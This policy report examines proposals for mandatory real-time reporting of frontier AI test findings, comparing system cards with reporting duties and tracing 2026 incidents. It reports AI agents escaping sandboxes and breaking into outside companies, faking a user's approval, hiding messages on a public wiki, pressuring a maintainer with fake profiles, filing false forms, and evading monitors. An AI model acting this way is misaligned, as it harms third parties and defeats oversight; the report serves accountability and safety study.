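# Mandatory real-time reporting of AI safety test findings: proposals and obstacles

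## What would be reported, and what do the terms mean?

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each law on the subject sets its own threshold, in computing power or revenue. These companies run safety tests, also called evaluations, on their models. The tests are structured trials for dangerous abilities, dangerous behaviour or weak safeguards. Some of the results are worrying, and the company mostly decides whom to tell and when. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that no US federal law clearly requires a report even when an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) breaks out of its test environment.

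Mandatory real-time reporting would require every frontier developer to tell a government body about a serious test finding soon after making it, whether or not anyone had come to harm. People who debate the idea often mean different things by "incident" and "real-time".

### What the tests look for

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards, gives a fair picture of the range. (A system card is a document that a developer publishes about a model, usually at release.)

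Some of the tests assess whether the model could help someone make weapons. Experts in biological and chemical defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated how much it had added, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2. On two automated tests of planning how to acquire a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare specialists needed to make a new kind.

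Other tests measure hacking ability, which means finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. The new model matched or beat its predecessor across Anthropic's own suite of hacking tests.

Testers also look for deception and attempts to escape human control, including lying, cheating on tasks, breaking out of the sandbox (the sealed computing environment in which a test runs) and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test). One model was among the most capable that Anthropic had tested at finishing a hidden side task without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

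Some findings concern the safeguards themselves. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a web page or email that an agent will read, hoping the agent will obey it. An automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan, and tuned on the same scenarios used in the test, succeeded in 57% of its attempts on coding tasks. An extra layer of filters reduced this to 13%. Anthropic's system sends risky-looking requests to an older model, and every successful attack in the runs without the extra filters came through that model.

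Very few of these results are clear warnings. In one test, a version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests ran a simulated political manipulation campaign and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, because the score was near the top of the scale and the model's targets were simulated users rather than people. Whoever writes a reporting rule has to decide what a company should do with a result like that.

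### When the tests happen

Testing starts well before a model is finished. Anthropic evaluates several "snapshots", versions saved during training, and makes its final judgement on the version it plans to release.

Staff often use a model before the public can, so developers have started to test models before internal use too. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card appeared in April 2026. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of that card, Anthropic kept the model out of its agentic tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen lines of assessment. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the most concerning behaviours, which were discovered only once employees were using the model under monitoring.

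That makes internal use a separate source of findings. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than one in ten thousand of the outputs it checked. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval before deleting something, and it satisfied the check by quoting words the user had never written.

Outside testers also produce results, which can take weeks to be published. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, recorded its observations on an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23. It published them 47 days later, on November 9, in a text that Anthropic had been able to review and edit for the model's system card. None of METR's headline conclusions indicated an emergency, but the example gives a sense of the usual delay between a finding and its publication.

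Testing also continues after release. Gray Swan runs regular competitions in which people attack models already on the market, and a test of a new model can reveal something about an older one.

### Test finding, near miss, incident

An invented model, Larch, can show what a law might require a developer to report.

A test finding is a result that bears on risk, whether or not anyone was harmed. For example, before release, testers ask an AI model called Larch to break into a replica of a power company's control system, and it succeeds in three of ten attempts. This result is a test finding even though the replica is sealed off, nobody outside has noticed anything, and Larch did what the testers asked.

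A week later, in a different test, Larch cannot find a file it needs and tries to fetch it from the open internet, which its instructions forbid. The request fails only because a setting that normally lets such traffic through happens to be off for maintenance. This is a near miss, since on another day the request would foreseeably have reached the internet.

By the following month, engineers are using Larch to repair the company's own code. Larch comes across a stored password, uses it to log in to a supplier's server and changes the settings there. This is an incident even if the supplier loses nothing, because an incident is an event in which a model causes harm or crosses a limit set for it.

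Sources use these terms differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents and call the harmful cases "harm events". They trace incidents back to a "hazard", a condition of the system itself, which becomes a "situation" once the system comes into contact with an outside environment. In their scheme, Larch's skill at attacking power companies is a hazard even if nothing ever results from it.

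Near misses matter to safety engineers because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, and another estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. No one knows whether AI incidents follow similar proportions, but if they do, a register of harmful events alone would record only a small part of what goes wrong.

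Real cases do not always fit under one heading. During an outside partner's test of Fable 5.1, the model could send code to a compiler outside its sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, it used the compiler to retrieve files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same. The partner classed the episode as borderline, and Anthropic rated it low in severity because the model hid nothing and altered nothing outside the test. The episode was a test finding, but it was arguably also an incident, since the model had crossed a boundary, even if nobody had spelled that boundary out.

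### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident", which is now the US government's term for events of this sort. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's own terminology. The federal agencies responsible for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity (CISA) issued this voluntary guidance in October 2026 for companies that train and test AI agents. It is meant mainly for organisations whose highly capable agents work on long tasks with little human supervision.

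An event qualifies as a control incident when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. The limits can be explicit or implicit. The event can happen in development, testing or use, and it counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a hidden instruction in an email causes an agent to leak files, the agencies treat the leak as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident.

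A "control near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". Larch's failed request to the internet would fit. The compiler episode is harder to classify because it depends on whether the model's action was "significant", which the definition leaves to judgement.

In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target of the harm, whereas in a control incident, as NIST, NSA and CISA put it, the AI system is the source. One event can be both. Larch's login to the supplier's server is a control incident for the developer and a cybersecurity incident for the supplier. But if thieves copied Larch's files, that would be a cybersecurity incident and not a control incident. An agent that made an unauthorised payment or moved a piece of machinery could cause a control incident without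 a cybersecurity incident.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) illustrates the difference with a case Anthropic disclosed in October. A model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Nobody had hacked the model, and the department said its systems were never compromised. A rule written for hacking would cover little of this, while the agencies' definition of a control incident seems to fit.

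That definition is broad, but it leaves out an important kind of test finding, in which a model shows a dangerous capability while following instructions. If testers ask a model to design a pathogen or attack a replica power grid and it does so well, there is no control incident, because the model took no uninstructed action. A rule that used only the agencies' wording would cover misbehavior but not these findings.

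### Real-time, mandatory and industry-wide

In reporting proposals, "real-time" usually means that an event triggers a report due within hours or days, rather than a live feed. US securities rules already work this way for cybersecurity incidents. The Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) notes that a public company must disclose such an incident within four business days if it judges the incident material to investors.

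One alternative is the periodic report. Anthropic regularly publishes a risk report covering all its models, and the August 2026 edition describes the position as of July 15, so it leaves out anything found after that date. Another alternative is continuous access, under which officials or outside evaluators can look at results inside the company as they arrive, without waiting for a report. The depth of that access matters a great deal. METR based its September observations about Mythos 5.2 on using the model and on some information from Anthropic, and it directs readers to a later assessment that drew on much more internal material.

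These arrangements can coexist. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) would reserve rapid reports for a small set of the most severe events and accept slower or periodic reports for many others. If a full report would interfere with fixing the problem, they suggest sending a bare notice quickly and the details later. Wei and Heim favour a similar approach for high-severity incidents.

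A real-time reporting rule would need to define when the clock starts. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. The delay was a matter of days if counted from discovery, but more than two months if counted from the event.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority, normally required by a law or order, while information sharing is a voluntary, continuing exchange that depends on trust. The Forum, an industry body, treats early results from a company's own testing as information sharing. It would generally leave the reporting of near misses voluntary too, arguing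 that too broad a duty would bury serious signals and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, instead recommends compulsory reporting of near misses and coverage of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The Forum's members are among the companies that such a duty would bind.

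A duty to report to government also differs from a duty to publish, because a law could require a confidential notice to an agency without requiring public disclosure.

"Industry-wide" means that the duty applies to every frontier developer, including those that would rather not take part. Voluntary schemes rarely include every company. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's member firms agreed to share safety information, and the pilot covered Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Elon Musk's xAI. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of some 800 American railroad companies joined a voluntary programme for reporting close calls. A duty can also be mandatory without being industry-wide, as when a government imposes it on one company by order or agreement.

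### The gap in US law

Suppose Larch's developer wants to keep the power-grid result to itself. No personal data has leaked, so the breach-notification laws in all 50 states do not apply. There has been no cybersecurity incident to disclose to investors. The Federal Trade Commission could act if the company had misled the public about the model's safety, but it would find it much harder to act over silence about a test. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company which discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly unless there is a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a sector-specific rule that applies. They also found no US incident-reporting system that generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it.

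The state laws written for frontier AI do not obviously close the gap. Arnold and Llerena object that these laws make reporting depend on facts such as whether an event shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which often nobody can establish without the information a report would supply. They also expect the most capable models to be those companies use internally, often with fewer safeguards and out of public view. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. One of the two models behind the agents was a powerful system OpenAI had not released.

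## How do voluntary system cards differ from a reporting duty?

Without a duty to report, outsiders learn of most test findings from system cards, which developers began publishing voluntarily. Some laws now require some kind of publication at release, but companies still choose most of the contents. Cards can be very detailed, but they are timed to product launches, so a finding from the middle of development usually stays inside the company until then.

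### A card from September 2026

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, has more than 200 pages. About 30 of them cover the catastrophic risks named in the company's own safety policy, mainly chemical and biological weapons, AI that automates research, and AI that works against the people in charge of it. Another 14 pages cover hacking. The longest part, at nearly 50 pages, covers lying, cheating, escapes from the sandbox and the ability to avoid monitors. The card also has 27 pages on the model's "welfare" (how it appears to regard its own situation) and 40 on how well it codes, reasons and does office work.

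Anthropic wrote the card and ran most of the tests itself. To check the section on misbehaviour, it gave an older model, Claude Mythos 5, a near-final draft and access to many of the staff's internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented anything or left out important concerns. The review rated the draft accurate and candid but included reservations about which findings it covered. Staff had grouped the compiler episode, in which Fable 5.1 reached files outside its sandbox, with two other observations from outside testers, but the draft did not describe those two individually. Anthropic replied that it needed a third party's approval to describe them and considered both less concerning than the compiler episode.

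The favourable verdict should not count for much, because it came from an AI model assessing its own maker. But the exchange shows that Anthropic knew of two findings that its readers could not examine. A regulator could have received them in confidence, though if they were as mild as Anthropic believes, a well-drafted rule might not have required Anthropic to report them.

Anthropic publishes a system card "alongside each model release", but few of its findings are dated. For instance, some of the training exercises that taught one model to operate a computer accidentally rewarded it for guessing login details. Similar cheating then turned up in exercises outside the training set. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from later training runs. Readers can tell only that this happened before September 1.

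Sometimes the most worrying result in a card concerns a different model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In response to the break-in, OpenAI had built a new test that gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted decoy targets in the surrounding test equipment, to see whether a model would cheat by attacking them. Astra never did, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had already released, mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards. This serious finding about a product already in use appeared in the next product's card, with no date given for it.

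### Cards and reports compared

The table compares cards like these with a hypothetical law under which a developer must notify a government body within five days of a serious finding. The right-hand column describes what such a law could require.

| | System card | Five-day reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Usually the day of release | Within five days of discovery |
| Contents | The company chooses most of them | The law sets a minimum |
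| Audience | Anyone | A government body, perhaps in confidence |
| Comparability | Each company has its own tests and risk levels | Common triggers and a common form, if the law sets them |
| Models never released | Usually no card | Covered, if the law includes internal use |
| Corrections | When the company sees fit | Compulsory updates |
| Silence | Criticism; in California, also a possible fine if a required publication is missing | A fine or other penalty |

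Comparing companies is hard even when they use the same test. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported results from a Gray Swan benchmark of prompt injection attacks. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had a 1.0% chance of success against Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and an 8.5% chance against OpenAI's Astra. But Anthropic's version had 1,804 attacks and OpenAI's had 1,810, and the safeguards differed too. In 23% of the Fable 5.1 runs, Anthropic's filters passed the request to an older model. Anthropic says rival models may or may not have had extra protection during the test. The gap is wide enough to suggest that Fable 5.1 is harder to trick, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

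Risk levels are even harder to compare. "Critical" is a level on OpenAI's scale of hacking ability, while Anthropic defines its own thresholds. OpenAI also warns that scores in its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because the tests and grading keep changing. A reporting law could require every company to report the same kinds of event, but it would not by itself make the scores comparable, because they would still come from different tests.

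Companies do correct their cards. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September, and one revision replaced health scores that came from a misconfigured test. Anthropic revised its Fable 5 card on June 25, 16 days after publication, to describe the risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low" instead of "low". Other corrections appear only in the next card. Gray Swan discovered that runs it had labelled "without thinking" in earlier Anthropic cards had let the models reason at length before answering, and Anthropic explained the error in the Fable 5.1 card. The companies deserve credit for these corrections, but outsiders can only count the errors that a company chooses to announce.

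Anthropic has published one system card for a model that it did not make generally available, which it described as a first. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's policy calls for a published discussion of risk when the company releases a significantly more capable model, so the requirement would not cover a model that stays inside the company. In July, OpenAI's model from the Hugging Face break-in had likewise not been released outside the company.

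### Tracing one finding

Astra's hacking ability is a good finding to trace because OpenAI announced it well before the card. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model is "Critical" if, without human help, it can either find and exploit severe unknown flaws in real software or carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026) reported that on August 7 OpenAI announced it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and that it paused some internal development. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) reported that the company was also slowing the model down. OpenAI later said it had paused any work with Astra that did not meet its new safeguards, which included encrypted copies of the model and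 monitoring that could page a person to stop a run.

*OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (ANI, 2026) reports that OpenAI based its warning on tests and expert assessments over "recent days". OpenAI also planned further testing with government agencies. The exact dates of the tests and assessments are not public, nor is the date when officials first heard of the problem.

*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported on September 1 that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power. OpenAI released Astra and its system card on September 3. The card confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level.

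OpenAI announced its conclusion publicly on August 7. If a five-day clock had started that day, a regulator would have had a report by August 12, 22 days before the system card. But if OpenAI reached its conclusion only two or three days before the announcement, it told the public sooner than the law would have required a report. The law might still have given the regulator more information, since it could have required the test results behind the announcement as well as the conclusion.

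The due date for a report would depend on what triggers the five-day deadline. If the trigger were the first test score that pointed towards the Critical level, the report might have been due before August 7. If it were a confirmed crossing of the threshold, the five days would have begun on some unpublished date between August 7 and September 3, because in early August OpenAI knew only that it could not rule out a crossing. If a rule requires reports only of confirmed crossings, they could easily come later than a company's voluntary disclosure that a crossing is possible.

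The dates for Mythos Preview are vaguer. Anthropic opened an early version to its staff on February 24. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, which led Anthropic to restrict the release. Anthropic published the system card on April 7, 42 days after internal use began, but does not give the date of the finding. If testers made the finding on the first day of internal use, a five-day rule would have brought it to a regulator by March 1, more than five weeks before the card. If they made it a week before publication, the report would have been due two days before the card.

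### Gaps in the record

In 2025 several companies published a model's system card after its release, or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and published no card, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. The companies were criticized but faced few other consequences.

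Practice has improved since then. Google and xAI published cards when they launched Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 in November 2025, and OpenAI published its card for Astra on the day of release.

The broadest measure of openness is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Since 2023, its team has scored major developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. For the December 2025 edition, seven companies submitted reports on their flagship models, and the team prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the 13 companies averaged 40 out of 100, well below the previous year. According to a longer account from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each, and disclosed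 nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them.

Part of the fall in these scores may come from stricter marking, because the team made several indicators stricter in the same year. The models Stanford CRFM lists, including Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3, are also old by now. And because the index also covers training data and environmental impact, a company could publish excellent safety tests and still get a mediocre total. What matters most here is Stanford HAI's broader conclusion that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on any pressure across the industry.

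Individual readers, reading one card at a time, have done most of the scrutiny of the 2026 cards. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's September card. Its main concern is that Anthropic's judgement rests largely on panels that may have included fewer than ten experts, with only three on chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that two of those three rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it 0, the lowest possible score. The reviewers also found it "highly concerning" that Anthropic had not asked third parties to verify its claim that the model falls short of the higher threshold, the one for replacing rare specialists.

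Anthropic released the next version in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the new model had not crossed the higher biological threshold, but wanted to know what score would have crossed it. A company that has not fixed the number in advance can always decide that the latest result falls short. A reporting duty would have the same problem if it let each developer judge whether its own findings were serious.

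### What cards do well

These critics could object only because Anthropic had published the material, and publication can change a company's behaviour quickly. The Fable 5 card of June 9 described a safeguard that would act on requests about building frontier language models without telling the user. This caused what the programmer Willison called a "huge outcry". Anthropic told *Wired* that it had made the wrong trade-off, apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. It changed the policy within 48 hours of the reaction, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A confidential notice to an agency would not have reached the people who objected.

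Cards also have room for context. In the simulated political campaigns, the tested version of Mythos 5.1 got median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Those figures would look alarming in a short notice, but in the card Anthropic could explain why it called the result inconclusive and add that the finished model refused to take part. An official who received only the notice would have to ask for that context.

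Voluntary system cards have room for detail, but that makes them long. The Fable 5 card ran to 319 pages, and the safeguard that caused the outcry was easy to miss.

Finally, developers can change a card as their tests change. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which the model designs DNA fragments to evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory. OpenAI retired two prompt injection tests that recent models had nearly mastered, and added the decoy test within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. A law that named particular tests would have trouble keeping up with such changes. But the same freedom would let a company drop a test because the results were embarrassing, and readers would have only the company's own explanation.

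### Why laws on publication do not produce real-time reports

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. This makes a launch without any card, like Grok 4's, much riskier for the company. The law does little to speed up reporting, because the duty begins with the release. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in May and releases the model in September can wait until September to publish and still comply fully.

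Because a voluntary system card comes out at launch, the worst findings may take longest to become public. A responsible company that finds something serious will often delay the launch while it works on safeguards, which also delays the card. If the company abandons the model, it may never publish the finding.

A duty to report at release also does little to get later findings disclosed. In the compiler episode, the outside partner's search of its records also implicated Fable 5, which had been on the market since June 9. Readers learned about the model's behaviour from its successor's system card on September 1, twelve weeks after Fable 5's release. The date of the partner's search is not public.

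Companies also build models for their own use. Larch, the hypothetical model that broke into a replica of a power company's control system, could repair its developer's code for years without ever being sold. The duty to publish begins when a model is released, so it would never apply to Larch.

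## What did the incidents of 2026 show about late or missing reports?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents in which their models had acted on real websites and computer systems during tests or other internal work. Several of the affected organisations had not noticed anything.

Public criticism of these cases tends to treat two kinds of delay as one. Detection delay is the time between an event and the developer noticing it. Reporting delay is the time between noticing it and telling the victim, a government or the public. A legal deadline that starts at discovery shortens only the reporting delay, so it matters which delay kept people waiting.

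### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype in a sandbox. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the agents searched for the answers to the test. They reached the internet on July 8, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke into parts of its production systems between July 11 and July 13. They took credentials and copied four private code repositories.

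Hugging Face noticed the incident before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had run from start to finish. The company had detected and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network, which at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, contacted the company again, and realized that the two companies were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

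OpenAI (2026) said in that first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the activity on its own network. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The dates in the technical report fit that account.

OpenAI took eight days from July 11 to raise the alarm and nine to connect the incident to Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection and the public a day later, and few legal deadlines would have made it report sooner.

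However, OpenAI had received warnings before the one on July 19. On May 26, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were probing the research network, and the on-call team advised there was no need to stop it. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They shut it down, made several fixes and told the software's maker about the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again a day later. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

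The deadline's starting point therefore matters more here than its length. If a five-day clock had started on July 5, a regulator would have had a report by July 10, the day before the break-in at Hugging Face began. If it had started on June 27, the report would have been due on July 2. Such a rule would have to cover events that stay inside a company's own network, as the federal agencies' definition of a control incident now does. A regulator probably could not have prevented the breach with a day's notice. According to OpenAI, the leaders of its incident response had not grasped the significance of the messages between agents, so a report written on July 5 might have described little more than a compromised server.

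OpenAI also decided how much to disclose. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's detailed account with OpenAI's short update. The update did reveal that agents had also used other people's accounts on four more services. The full technical report followed on August 26, which was 36 days after the first statement.

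OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented". GovAI reports that the company notified EU authorities, but that officials in California, OpenAI's home state, said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by July 24 it had identified three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real company's systems. The models were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of data in a simulated exercise. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

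In the case Anthropic considered most serious, the model extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model published malicious software on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the software, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. The third model broke into a company's web application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

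The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so it had gone undetected for between 85 and 114 days. Anthropic then took three days, two of them a weekend, to send notices to the three companies and to Irregular, the partner that had built the tests. The notices went out on Monday, July 27, and Anthropic published its account on July 30. The two companies it had reached had not detected anything, and it was still trying to contact the third. The account mentions no notice to a government body.

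In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of test runs that its first search had missed. One of them contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The break-in had gone undetected for at least six months. Anthropic disclosed it on September 9, after notifying everyone affected. That was between 9 and 39 days after finding it, depending on the date of the discovery in August. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

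In September, Anthropic also withdrew part of its July account. It had described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything they encountered was simulated. After weeks of further analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away strong evidence that the systems were real. It said that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. The July account was still useful because it warned the affected companies and other developers six weeks earlier, but a regulator that received only that account would have been left with the wrong explanation.

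The evidence for when Anthropic detected the incidents comes largely from Anthropic itself. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen anomalous activity in the test environments before July 23, such as unexpected network traffic. Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed the question. Anthropic had said publicly that neither company knew about the misconfiguration before the review, but that does not rule out someone having seen anomalous activity. If someone did see a warning sign in May or June, part of the apparent delay in detection was a delay in reporting.

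### Visa forms and a police tip

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a group of milder episodes. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories, which include submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data. Some involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and notified each affected agency, and that the known cases had minimal real-world effect. It did not name the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

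Two of the agencies soon became public anyway. The State Department confirmed the 20 visa applications. In *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, Aydogan (2026) reports that a model filed one in May and 19 in August, and that Anthropic told the department on October 8. That was 130 to 160 days after the first application and 38 to 68 days after the August ones. Aydogan does not say when Anthropic noticed the applications, so it is unclear how much a reporting deadline could have shortened the delay. The department processed none of the applications. The White House responded by telling AI companies that disclosing such incidents was now mandatory.

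The dates are much better documented for the false tip to the Philadelphia police. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) draws on statements from both sides. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but not filling in forms. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, it submitted a made-up sighting of someone who matched a description through the department's page on unsolved murders.

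Anthropic told the police that it discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later. It notified them on October 7 and published on October 9. Detection therefore took 72 of the 81 days before the police were notified. The tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators, but the police still called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable.

### How much time a deadline would have saved

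The table compares the cases. All dates are from 2026, and the reporting delay is the time between when the developer discovered the incident and when it notified those affected.

| | Hugging Face | Three companies | Fourth break-in | Visa forms | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | July 11–13 | From April | January | May and August | July 18 |
| Developer noticed | July 19 | July 23–24 | August | Unclear | September 28 |
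| Those affected told | July 20 | July 27, one not yet reached | By September 9 | October 8 | October 7 |
| Government told | EU authorities, date unclear | No notice mentioned | Unclear | October 8 | October 7 |
| Public told | July 21 | July 30 | September 9 | October 9 | October 9 |
| Detection delay | 8 days | 85–114 days for the earliest | 6–8 months | Unclear | 72 days |
| Reporting delay | 1 day | 3 days | At most 39 days | Unclear | 9 days |

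A five-day deadline would have changed little for the cases with firm dates. OpenAI notified Hugging Face within five days of discovery, and Anthropic also notified the three companies within five days. The Philadelphia police would have heard by October 3, four days sooner, after a total wait of 77 days instead of 81. A government body might have received reports that the companies did not otherwise send it, but not much before the public read about the same events.

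Better monitoring would have helped more in these cases. Anthropic acknowledged that it would have found the misconfiguration sooner if it had watched its evaluation logs in real time. The fourth break-in had been recorded in its stored transcripts since January.

Prompt reports can still help other companies detect incidents sooner. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI went public, and within another day it found a break-in that had gone unnoticed since April. If OpenAI's staff had reported what they saw in May or June, and a regulator had passed on a warning, Anthropic might have looked earlier, though nobody can know. A reporting deadline would shorten the detection delays that one developer's late report can cause at others.

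These figures probably make the companies look better at reporting than they are, because they leave out developers that stay quiet. A delay can be calculated only when a developer discloses an incident and says when it discovered it.

### What outsiders found first

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published its own account of hacking tests on Claude Mythos 5. It had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to an August 10 letter from the office of Rep. Casar, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure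 the person overseeing it. The institute found this because it ran the tests itself. Anthropic published its own analysis on October 23, 80 days after the institute published its account.

OpenAI's reputation for openness suffered most from a case that involved no break-in. Its agents had used DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board for cheating on tests. In late August, two researchers searching the web for stray AI agents found more than 15,000 agent edits there, and Reuters reported their findings on September 4. Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board* says that the activity began in May and that, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI had known about it for weeks.

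OpenAI said it had acted in good faith and had disclosed relevant incidents. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that incident. That is partly fair, since the technical report had a defined subject and editing an open wiki is very different from stealing credentials. But the report also described agents leaving notes for one another on an internal system as an important part of what led to the breach. Agents had done the same thing in public thousands of times, which was relevant to anyone trying to understand that behaviour, and OpenAI was not required to report it anywhere else.

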